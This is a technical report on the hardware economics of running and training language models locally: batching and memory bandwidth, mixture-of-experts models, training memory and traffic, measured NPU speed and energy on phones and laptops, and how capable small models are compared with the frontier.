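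Data centres avoid most of this waste by batching, which means serving many users with one reading of the weights. The GPU reads a piece of the weights, applies it to the latest token of every user's conversation, and moves on to the next piece. Erdil gives the time for one round, in which every user gets one token:

time = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × weights × users ÷ peak rate)

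The first term does not depend on the number of users, and it is the larger of the two for up to 228 users. So in this simple version of the calculation, the GPU serves 228 people as quickly as it serves one, at 1/228 of the cost per token.

Processing requests in batches greatly reduces the cost per token. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At 16 bits, its memory allows at most 209 tokens a second for one user of the example model, so a million tokens cost at least $2.65. With a batch of 295, where the two limits meet on that chip, they would cost about one cent. Erdil cites a 2024 market price of 20 cents per million tokens for a model of this size. No company could offer that price if it gave each customer a separate GPU.

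The market price was still about 20 times the theoretical minimum, and the KV cache is one likely reason. All users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. If each of Rubin's 228 users has a conversation of 1,000 tokens, their caches total 30 gigabytes, which the GPU has to read in every round. Its total output is then about 129,000 tokens a second, which is 28 times what one user would get, rather than 228 times. With conversations of 8,192 tokens, the gain is less than fivefold. Developers therefore work hard to shrink the cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

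Batching is becoming more important because GPUs' arithmetic speed is improving faster than their memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. As this gap widens, a GPU must serve more users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

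A laptop normally has one user, so it has no requests to batch. Its owner could ask for several candidate answers at once, which is how Hao and colleagues used the idle matrix unit in a phone's NPU. Otherwise the laptop reads 4 gigabytes for every token. A company that sells AI services has a good economic reason to use a few large GPUs instead of many small chips, but that does not stop a person with a laptop from running the model.

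### Mixture-of-experts models

The example model uses nearly every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, has 236 billion and uses 21 billion.

The decode formula counts only the weights that the chip reads. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V2 reads about 10.5 gigabytes per token, so the example laptop's bandwidth would allow 13 tokens a second, compared with 4 for an ordinary model with 70 billion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to store all 118 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes of memory that Panther Lake supports. If the experts were kept on a flash drive, each token would take up to 2.6 seconds at the 4 gigabytes a second that Ma and Patterson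 give for a flash card.

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, write that PCs with AI chips run DeepSeek-V2 at nearly 20 tokens a second, or even twice that. They do not say whether the NPU or the GPU ran the model. By the formula, 20 tokens a second at 4 bits requires at least 210 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, so these PCs must have faster memory than the example laptop. They also mention that a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000, runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second.

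Mixture-of-experts models suit a single user better than a batch, as far as bandwidth is concerned, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, and the choices are random, the share of experts that a batch of b tokens needs is

1 − (1 − 8/256)ᵇ

This is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100 tokens. A data centre therefore reads nearly all the weights in every round and needs much larger batches to keep its arithmetic units busy. A laptop processing a long prompt would likewise have to read all 118 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V2 at least once during prefill.

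For someone who wants to run a powerful model at home, these models make the amount of memory a tighter constraint than its speed.

### Memory and arithmetic for training

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the memory that training needs for each weight, and engineers still use the result. It assumes training in a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers with Adam, a common method for updating weights:

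- 2 bytes for the weight in 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, also in 16 bits
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, because small updates would vanish in 16-bit rounding
- 4 bytes for a running average of the weight's past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares, which Adam uses to adjust the size of each update

The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for the example model. That is 32 times the memory the quantized model needs for inference.

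Training also needs memory for the intermediate results from each layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take up 60 gigabytes for a model with 1.5 billion weights and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed reduces this to about 8 gigabytes but adds 33% to the computation.

Training can use less than 16 bytes per weight with shorter number formats or simpler update methods, and LoRA, which Zheng and colleagues used on phones, avoids most of that memory use. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed that several machines can also split the stored numbers between them. If 16 laptops each hold a sixteenth of the numbers, each needs only 8 gigabytes for them, but the laptops then have to send each other weights throughout the calculation.

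The arithmetic follows a rule from Kaplan and colleagues:

training operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Two of the six operations are the forward calculation, the same as in inference. The backward calculation takes about twice as many because it computes two things for each layer: how the layer's weights should change and what error to pass back to the previous layer. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page gives about 15 trillion training tokens, so training the model took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

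At 40% of its peak, the laptop's NPU would perform 20 trillion operations a second and finish in about 1,140 years. This estimate favors the NPU because its peak of 50 TOPS is for 8-bit integers, a format developers do not normally use to train language models. The 40% also comes from much better hardware. Meta reached 38–43% of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Kumaresan's training program reached 3.5% on Apple's Neural Engine, and at that percentage of its peak the laptop's NPU would take 13,000 years.

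The rule is approximate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's team left the vocabulary tables out of its count of weights, while the later Chinchilla study counted all weights. This choice changes the result for the example model by about 13%. The rule also ignores attention. In a training benchmark for this model, with texts of 8,192 tokens, Nvidia counts about 20% more operations than the rule gives. For mixture-of-experts models, only the weights that each token uses count, so these models take less computation to train than others of the same size.

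At 40% of peak, the rule predicts that training would take one H100 about 506,000 hours. Nvidia's benchmark, which uses faster 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s, implies about 353,000. Meta reports 1.46 million hours for the actual run, nearly three times the prediction, but doesn't explain what took up the time. The rule is therefore more likely to underestimate the NPU's training time than to overestimate it. Developers have since moved to longer training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of about the same size, was trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens. That training would take the NPU over 2,700 years.

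But 100,000 laptops could do one laptop's 1,140 years of work in about four days if they could divide it perfectly. The amount of computation alone therefore does not rule out training on ordinary computers. The larger obstacle is the data they would have to exchange.

### Traffic between machines

The simplest way to divide training is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes different texts. At the end of each step, the machines average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

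The example model's gradients take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 21 minutes. Averaging them across machines takes two rounds, one to add up the gradients and one to distribute the result. In the usual method, each of N machines sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data (*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, 2026). With many machines, this approaches 32 gigabytes in each direction, or 43 minutes per step. Many home connections upload more slowly than they download, which would make each step take longer.

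Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step to train its largest Llama 3 model. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take about 940,000 steps. Exchanging gradients takes 43 minutes per step, so the exchanges alone would take 76 years, and adding laptops would not shorten them. One laptop at 40% of peak processes about a million tokens in 43 minutes, so 15 or so could finish a step's arithmetic in that time, and any more would mostly wait for the exchange.

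Larger steps would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens in a step do little to improve the model. Kaplan and colleagues put the ideal step size at one to two million tokens for the largest models they could train. Dividing the 128 gigabytes of memory among the laptops, as in *ZeRO*, increases the traffic by half, so the exchange takes about 64 minutes per step.

Meta's GPUs had links of 400 gigabits a second, which could exchange the same 32 gigabytes in 0.64 seconds. At that speed, all 940,000 exchanges would take a week, and much of the traffic can flow while the GPUs calculate. These figures are for plain data parallelism, but researchers have since found ways to exchange gradients far less often or in compressed form.

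Inference needs much less traffic than training, even when a model is too big for one machine. Two laptops can each hold half the layers. The first runs its half, then sends the second the 4,096 numbers that represent the current token. At 16 bits each, these take up about 8 kilobytes, which takes less than a millisecond to send at 100 megabits a second. One exchange of gradients involves about 4 million times as much data.

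Splitting the model the same way would not make training practical. Each boundary would have to carry 8 kilobytes forward and 8 back for every token, or 131 gigabytes in each direction for a step of 16 million tokens. Generating an answer needs little traffic because a person reads only a few dozen tokens a second, while training has to process trillions. Even in inference, sending the 8 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt across the boundary takes about two-thirds of a second, twice as long as the NPU's arithmetic.

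For small messages, network delay matters more than bandwidth, as Ma and Patterson point out for data centres. If four laptops split a model between them and each message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the delay alone limits one user to 12.5 tokens a second, because every token has to pass through all four laptops and return to the first before the next can start. The laptops also work in turn, so splitting the model lets them run a bigger one but doesn't make it run faster.

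Splitting each layer across machines lets them work at the same time, but they must combine results about four times per layer. With 32 layers, that makes 128 exchanges per token, or more than two and a half seconds of delay on the same network. In a data centre, where Erdil assumes a delay of about a microsecond between neighbouring GPUs, the technique works well until extra GPUs add more delay than they save. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, Erdil calculates a top speed of 966 tokens a second, reached with 11 H100s.

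When the model fits on one machine, it doesn't have to be split across several, so the machines don't need to exchange data to run it. It would take about 3,900 such laptops to match the 129,000 tokens a second of one fully loaded Rubin GPU, but they could be anywhere, and their owners may have bought them for other work. The only large transfer is the download of the model, which takes a little over five minutes at 100 megabits a second.

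## Measured speed and energy on real devices

The most detailed measurements of language models on consumer NPUs come from phones. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested four Android phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025. They ran five models, with 1 to 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, on the phones' CPUs, GPUs and NPUs. They used five programs to run the models, for a total of more than 400 configurations. The team cooled each phone beforehand, switched off its screen and network connections, and ran every test at least three times after a warm-up.

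The standard test used a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The table shows results for one phone, the OnePlus 15, and one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, so lower is better.

| Processor and program | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Prefill energy, mJ/token | Decode energy, mJ/token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
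| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 15 | 97 | 18.1 |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 11 | 140 | 18.0 |
| NPU, GENIE (Qualcomm) | 1,464 | 23 | 5.6 | 320 | 19.3 |
| NPU, MNN (Alibaba) | 701 | 10 | 8.1 | 250 | 18.7 |
| NPU, llama.cpp | 115 | 33 | 76 | 160 | 18.2 |
| NPU, MLLM | 967 | 34 | 4.1 | 87 | 23.0 |

At its best, the NPU processed the prompt (prefill) about twice as fast as the GPU and five times as fast as the CPU, but the CPU generated the answer (decode) fastest. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. With the smallest, a Llama with 1 billion weights, prefill peaked at 2,322 tokens a second on an NPU and decode at 76 on a CPU. The main exception was the largest, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. On the three newer phones, its decode was slightly faster on the NPU with GENIE, at 14 to 17 tokens a second, than on the CPU, at 13 to 14.

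### The same NPU at a tenth of the speed

llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program, read the prompt at less than a tenth of GENIE's speed on the same NPU. GENIE does its large multiplications on the NPU's matrix unit, which Cai's team measured at 7.96 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The version of llama.cpp that they tested used only the vector unit, which reached 0.33 trillion. Anyone who judged the phone by llama.cpp would conclude that its NPU was slower than its CPU.

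Decode makes little use of the matrix unit, so llama.cpp lost no speed there. The paper's table lists 33 tokens a second for llama.cpp, as above, but its text gives 22.8, about the same as GENIE. MNN uses the same Qualcomm routines as GENIE but runs attention on the CPU. The NPU and CPU therefore have to keep exchanging data and converting its layout, which roughly halves the prefill speed.

These results are for particular versions of the software. llama.cpp's NPU code failed on two of the models, with a perplexity above 1,000, which the team traced to a faulty memory read. Now that Qualcomm has documented the matrix unit's instructions, open-source developers may well close much of the gap.

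The number format of activations, the values that pass between a model's layers, also makes a large difference. GENIE can keep them as floating-point numbers or convert them to 16-bit integers. Converting them made GENIE 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast on two Llama models, in both prefill and decode, and cut the energy per token by more than half. But perplexity rose by 20.7% for the model with 1 billion weights and by 4.7% for the one with 3 billion.

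GENIE loses accuracy even with 16-bit activations, which are normally precise enough, because it fixes one scale factor in advance for a whole grid that can hold 262,144 activations. A single extreme value then stretches the range and leaves too few steps for the ordinary values. MLLM also uses integer activations, which probably explains much of its higher perplexity in the table. Speed results for NPUs therefore need to be reported with a measure of output quality.

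### Why NPUs decode slowly

On the Xiaomi 15, Cai's team measured the memory bandwidth that limits decode at 39.7 gigabytes a second from main memory to the NPU, against 57 to 60 for the CPU and GPU. The 1.5-billion-weight model takes up about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits, so these bandwidths would allow roughly 53 tokens a second on the NPU and 76 to 80 on the CPU. The CPU produced 54 tokens a second and the NPU, running GENIE, produced 21, so bandwidth accounts for only part of the NPU's deficit.

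Even the bandwidth depends on the software. The NPU's copying circuits can bring data into its scratchpad at 74 gigabytes a second, faster than the CPU can read. To benefit from that speed, a program has to copy the next piece of data while the NPU calculates with the current one, and each piece must be larger than about a megabyte. A simple program that alternates between copying and calculating gets about 44 gigabytes a second.

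The rest of the deficit comes largely from overhead. Producing one token takes about 533 operations. Many need only 1 to 3 microseconds of calculation, but a round trip between the CPU and the NPU takes 20 to 30 microseconds. If every operation needed its own round trip, the round trips alone would take 11 to 16 milliseconds per token. Attention is slowed the most, because its multiplications are small and repeatedly read the KV cache. Two of these multiplications took about 10 to 13 times as long on the NPU as on the CPU.

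Qualcomm's software also compiles a model for a fixed maximum context and computes over its full length, however short the conversation is. Raising the maximum from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed the smallest Llama from 61.6 to 47.0 tokens a second.

An NPU can be faster at decode than a GPU with the same memory bandwidth. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (Prieto and Abad, 2025) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion weights on an NPU designed by the company RaiderChip. It compared the NPU with an Intel desktop CPU and with the CPU and GPU of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The NPU's memory bandwidth was set to 102 gigabytes a second to match the Jetson's. The NPU generated over 50% more tokens a second than the Jetson's GPU with 16-bit weights, and over 70% more with 4-bit weights.

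RaiderChip's design differs from the NPUs in phones and laptops. It ran on a reprogrammable chip with high-bandwidth memory and drew about 24 watts, compared with 20 for the GPU. But its eight copying circuits are built to use all the available bandwidth, which suggests that phone NPUs decode slowly because of how their makers designed and programmed them.

### Energy per token

In the phone tests, the NPU's energy advantage also depended on whether it was processing the prompt or generating the answer. On the OnePlus 15, GENIE used half as much energy per token as the GPU when processing the prompt, but more than three times as much as the CPU when generating the answer. MLLM used slightly less energy than the CPU when generating the answer, with some loss of quality.

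If the same rates held for a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, GENIE on the NPU would use about 102 joules and llama.cpp on the CPU about 44. Prefill on the NPU followed by decode on the CPU would use 35 joules and take about 6 seconds, the fastest of the three. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*, a 2025 paper on phones, describes prefill on the NPU as standard practice in both industry and research. Cai's team considers switching processors between the phases promising, but notes that moving the intermediate data adds overhead, which this estimate leaves out.

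The default settings also waste energy. The CPU checks at intervals whether the NPU has finished, and the NPU goes to sleep and wakes between operations. Cai and colleagues estimate that adjusting both settings and slowing the CPU could cut the energy a phone uses for NPU inference by about 53%, with prefill as fast as before and decode about 14% slower. GENIE would use more energy than the CPU for each token of an answer even if its measured energy were halved.

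A device without an NPU can therefore run the same small models, and it often generates text faster once it has processed the prompt. However, it processes long prompts more slowly and drains its battery somewhat faster. A rule that covered only devices with NPUs would miss many machines that run these models just as well.

### Laptops

Laptop NPUs have been studied less. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, a comparison from September 2026, lists the NPUs in Intel's Lunar Lake and AMD's Ryzen AI 300 processors as not yet benchmarked.

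*TileFuse* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a laptop version of the phone study. The team wrote its own software for AMD's XDNA 2 NPU and tested it on two processors, the Ryzen AI 7 350 and the Ryzen AI 9 HX 370. Both have the same NPU design, but the HX 370's integrated GPU has twice as many cores. The NPU did the large matrix multiplications and the GPU did everything else, including attention. The team compared this arrangement with llama.cpp running on the GPU alone.

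On the 350, the NPU halved the prefill time for a 2,048-token prompt to a 4-bit Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, from 8.2 seconds to 4.1. On the HX 370, it cut the time only from 4.9 seconds to 4.2. With a 256-token prompt, the HX 370 was faster without the NPU, and with 8-bit weights it was faster without the NPU at every prompt length tested.

The energy savings were larger. For a 4,096-token prompt, using the NPU cut the whole machine's energy use by 64.6% on the 350 and 52.8% on the HX 370.

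Processing a 1,024-token prompt took 2.0 seconds on the 350's NPU, about six times as long as the roofline estimate for a similar laptop. The estimate assumed 50 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, whereas Pang's software multiplied 16-bit numbers and reached at most 12 trillion operations a second.

The GPU was faster than the NPU at decode on both laptops. Each multiplication takes a few hundred microseconds, but starting and reconfiguring the NPU takes milliseconds. *FastTPS* (2026) describes a way to speed up decode on the same family of NPUs, but its timings leave out CPU overhead, so they do not show how quickly a user would get an answer.

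The GPU and NPU can also share the work of prefill. Jun, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroMosaic*, had both work at once on three AMD processors, all with the same NPU design:

| Processor | Integrated GPU cores | Speed-up over GPU alone | Speed-up over mainly using the NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 7 350 | 8 | 2.30× | 1.35× |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 16 | 1.50× | 1.60× |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 40 | 1.17× | 2.86× |

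Judging by these averages, relying mainly on the NPU in the Max+ 395 was less than half as fast as using the GPU alone. An NPU helps most in a cheap laptop with a small GPU. To share the work, the software also needs about eight hours to find a good schedule for each combination of model and processor.

The two studies share several authors, and AMD employees worked on the second. Both cover only AMD's NPU, which researchers can program at a low level more easily than rival NPUs. They do not show how Intel's, Qualcomm's or Apple's laptop NPUs would compare.

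### Heat

Cai's team measured cool phones, so its figures are for short bursts of use. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous use. Four devices ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, answering the same 258-token prompt 20 times with a one-second rest between runs.

Only one of the four devices, a small hobbyist computer called the Raspberry Pi 5, used an NPU. Its NPU was a Hailo-10H, a plug-in accelerator with its own memory, rated at 40 TOPS. The iPhone 16 Pro, the Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 ran the model on their GPUs.

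The iPhone peaked at 40 tokens a second and fell to 24 as it heated up. The Samsung fell from a peak of 12 to about 10. The laptop averaged 132 on battery. The Hailo stayed at 6.9 tokens a second throughout, so a 500-token answer takes 72 seconds. Its temperature never rose above 60°C.

The Hailo's steadiness may come more from its low power use than from its design, since a chip that uses so little power produces little heat. Phone NPUs can overheat, as Zheng and colleagues found when they trained models on them without an external cooler.

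Tummalapalli's team reports 270 millijoules per token for the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo and 297 for the RTX 4050, but warns against comparing them directly because the first figure is meant to cover the whole computer and the second only the GPU. The Hailo figure is also doubtful because it is based on a measured 1.87 watts under load, while the paper lists 3.5 watts for the same system when idle. At 3.5 watts, each token would take about 506 millijoules.

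Settings matter as much here as in the NPU tests. The Samsung took 91 seconds to read the prompt, which the team attributes to splitting the prompt into small pieces to limit heat. Cai's team ran the same model with the same program, MLC-LLM, on a Xiaomi phone with the same Snapdragon chip, and that phone read prompts about 50 times as fast.

### Using the idle arithmetic

All of these tests served one user at a time, which leaves an NPU's matrix unit mostly idle during decode. Researchers have tried several ways to use that idle capacity.

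Hao and colleagues used parallel sampling on phones. The model generates several answers to the same question at once, and the software keeps the best. This can improve the answer but does not produce a single answer any sooner. The extra answers add little time until the NPU's vector units become the bottleneck.

Speculative decoding aims to generate text faster. It works like DeepSeek-V3's prediction module, except that a separate small model guesses the next several tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. *LEVER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to run models too big for a phone's memory. The small model stayed in memory, while the phone read the large one from flash storage for every check. Without speculative decoding, a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 1.08 seconds per token on a OnePlus 12, including 0.99 seconds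 to read from flash.

The team's method drafts a tree of possible continuations, which the NPU checks together. Across three phones, four models and four sets of tasks, it averaged 2.93 times the speed of decoding without speculation and 1.5 times the speed of a simpler form of speculation. On the OnePlus 12, models with 8 billion weights still reached only 1.7 to 2.9 tokens a second on coding and mathematics tasks.

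Most of the gain came from reading the flash less often. When the whole Llama model was in memory, the same method produced 4.2 to 5.5 tokens a second. Cai's team got 8.7 tokens a second from a slightly smaller model with ordinary decoding on the CPU of a phone with the same chip. Checking more guesses also takes longer on a phone, where doubling the number of guessed tokens from 16 to 32 raised the time for each check from 828 to 1,255 milliseconds.

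Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks, often 32 tokens long, and fill it in over several passes, working on all the positions at once. This suits a matrix unit much better than producing one token at a time. Wang, Sun and Ren ran LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on three OnePlus phones (*Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, 2026). Their software used the NPU for the main passes and the CPU to revise uncertain tokens. LLaDA ran 17 to 42 times as fast this way as on the CPU alone.

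LLaDA was up to 3.9 times as fast as an ordinary Llama model of the same size on the two newer phones, but slower on the oldest. In tests of 200 questions each, LLaDA solved 43.5% of the mathematics problems, while Llama solved 31% on the NPU. LLaDA did worse at choosing sensible endings for short passages, with 49.5% correct against Llama's 60%.

The speed comparison depends on how well the ordinary model runs. On the researchers' main test phone, LLaDA took 16 seconds to write 128 tokens in answer to mathematics problems. On another phone with the same chip, Cai's team used an ordinary model with 7 billion weights to generate about 13 tokens a second, which works out to about ten seconds for 128 tokens.

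## How capable the models that fit on a personal computer are

A computer's memory limits the size of the model it can run, and larger models are usually more capable. Researchers often measure the gap between small models and the frontier, the most capable models available at a given time, by counting how many months small models take to match frontier performance.

### Models for one gaming GPU

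In 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming GPU matched, on average, the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch did not test the models on such a GPU. It calculated that a 4-bit model with up to 28 billion weights would fit on an RTX 4090, and one with up to 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It then collected scores for the best models below those limits, using four measures:

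| Measure | How it works | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects, with up to ten possible answers each | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combines several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them | 12.4 months |

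For each measure, Epoch fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the frontier, then averaged the distance between them. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, reached 74% the following July. By then, a newer frontier model, xAI's Grok 4, had scored 87%.

The first three measures overlap, so they do not independently confirm one another. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that, although its votes measure which answer people prefer, not whether it is correct. The small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

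### The best open models are too big for a laptop

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and treated an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

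The four-month figure does not apply to models that fit on a laptop. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the leading open models with a score of 151.6, but it belongs to a family of models with about a trillion weights each. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size would take up over 500 gigabytes.

Epoch's data also include a laptop-sized model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. That score is between those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, released in April 2025), which puts Qwen 3.5 Flash roughly 10 to 12 months behind the frontier. It was 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released a few days earlier. The lag is a rough estimate, because the margin of error on Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, but it agrees with Epoch's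 2025 result.

### A million questions

A model can be a year behind the frontier and still be good enough for most of what people ask. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, tested this in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) with about a million questions, each asked with no follow-up. About half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The team ran more than 20 local models on eight accelerators, ranging from an Apple desktop to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They counted a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion weights per token.

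The paper reports that local models answered 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, so it assumes that the user always picks the best local model for each question. The paper also reports that the share rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The 2025 figure is for a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August of that year.

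Nobody can choose that well before seeing the answers, and a large pool of models gets some questions right by luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten possible answers, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck matters less than this. But it helps explain why the pool of local models beat a pool of three frontier models on three of the four sets of questions. The researchers attribute this result to having more local models to choose from.

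The rise from 23.2% to 71.3% is partly due to bigger machines. The 2023 figure comes from Mixtral 8x7B on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the 2025 figure from gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max desktop with 128 gigabytes. Models of the same size improved more slowly. Llama 3.1 8B, the team's best local model for 2024, answered 48.7% of the questions, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, answered 57.5%. Qwen3-14B, about the largest model a 16-gigabyte laptop can hold, answered 60%.

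The definition of success also depends on the question. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and a tie counted as a success. gpt-oss-120b succeeded on about 89% of these prompts. On the main set of reasoning problems, which have reference answers, it got 65% right, compared with 83% for GPT-5. Even the whole pool of local models succeeded only about 60% of the time in architecture and engineering, compared with more than 93% in creative subjects.

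In the hardest sixth of a sample of reasoning problems, the share solved rose only slightly, from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025. This is partly because the team graded each problem's difficulty by the smallest open model that could solve it, so the hardest group includes the problems that none of those models could solve.

The study provides little evidence about NPUs. The researchers tested no laptop NPU, and on the Mac they measured the GPU's power use. They did, however, run a few small models on an iPhone 16 Pro, where a 4-bit Qwen3-4B answered 38% of a subset of the questions correctly, compared with 44.5% on the Mac. They treat this as an NPU result, but they used Apple's Core ML, so the phone's CPU or GPU may have done some of the computation.

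### What fits in 16, 32 and 128 gigabytes

Epoch's formula for memory use adds together the weights, the KV cache and the overhead of the software that runs the model. With scale factors included, a 4-bit weight takes up about 0.54 bytes. A gaming GPU has its memory largely to itself, but a laptop's operating system and open programs need some of the shared memory. Suppose they take 5 gigabytes, the model's software 2, and the cache for a short conversation 1. Then

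largest model, in billions of weights = (memory in gigabytes − 8) ÷ 0.54

| Memory | Room for weights | Largest 4-bit model | Example that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 8 GB | 15 billion weights | Qwen3-14B |
| 32 GB | 24 GB | 44 billion weights | Qwen3.8-27B |
| 128 GB | 120 GB | 220 billion weights | gpt-oss-120b |

Model files can be larger than the formula predicts. Morph's *Best Ollama Models (2026)* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B at 17 gigabytes, while the formula predicts 14.6. It also states that gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Epoch lists that model at 22 billion weights, or about 12 gigabytes by the formula, which would leave only about 4 gigabytes for everything else.

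Long conversations reduce the size of the model that fits. Epoch estimates that the cache for 20,000 tokens takes about 16 gigabytes, which would cut the largest model for a 32-gigabyte laptop from 44 billion weights to about 16 billion. Many recent models need much less memory for the cache. The 8-billion-weight Llama model from the earlier calculations would need 2.6 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

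A smaller version of a model sometimes performs nearly as well as a larger one. In Epoch's 2025 data, Qwen3-14B scored 60% on GPQA-Diamond and the 32-billion-weight version scored 67%, while on the Artificial Analysis index they scored the same.

Developers can also fit a larger model on a small machine by compressing it further. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cutting Qwen3-14B from 16 bits per weight to 4 lowered its score on a graduate-level test from 54.5% to 49.0%. It still scored slightly better than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which takes up about as much memory. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, from November 2026, describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or about 1.75 bits per weight. "Ternary" means that each weight can have only three values. The company built the model to work with files and tools on the user's own device, and it would leave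 plenty of memory free on a 16-gigabyte laptop.

### Small models in late 2026

On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model has the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index of any model with fewer than 150 billion weights.

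| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 14 GB | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | 20 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 67 GB | 23 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus lookup tables | 19 GB, plus tables | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not disclosed | runs in data centres | 28 |

GPT-6 Luna is not OpenAI's strongest model, so the gap to the frontier is more than three points. Artificial Analysis has made its index harder since 2025, when small models scored around 50, so the old and new scores are not comparable. Qwen4 scored 25 at the highest reasoning setting, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which takes time on a laptop.

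According to the news report's headline, the model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which is about right for its 35 billion main weights at 4 bits. But according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, the download contains about 57 billion weights, including 20 billion in tables for looking up short sequences of tokens. At 4 bits, the whole download would take up 31 gigabytes. The model needs only a few rows of the tables for each token, so the software could probably leave the tables on the laptop's drive.

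### Agent tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to the results. Many recent small models are designed to work as agents. Alibaba compared models on 12 benchmarks, several of which test agents. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of the 12 and the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six, including tests of software engineering and office automation.

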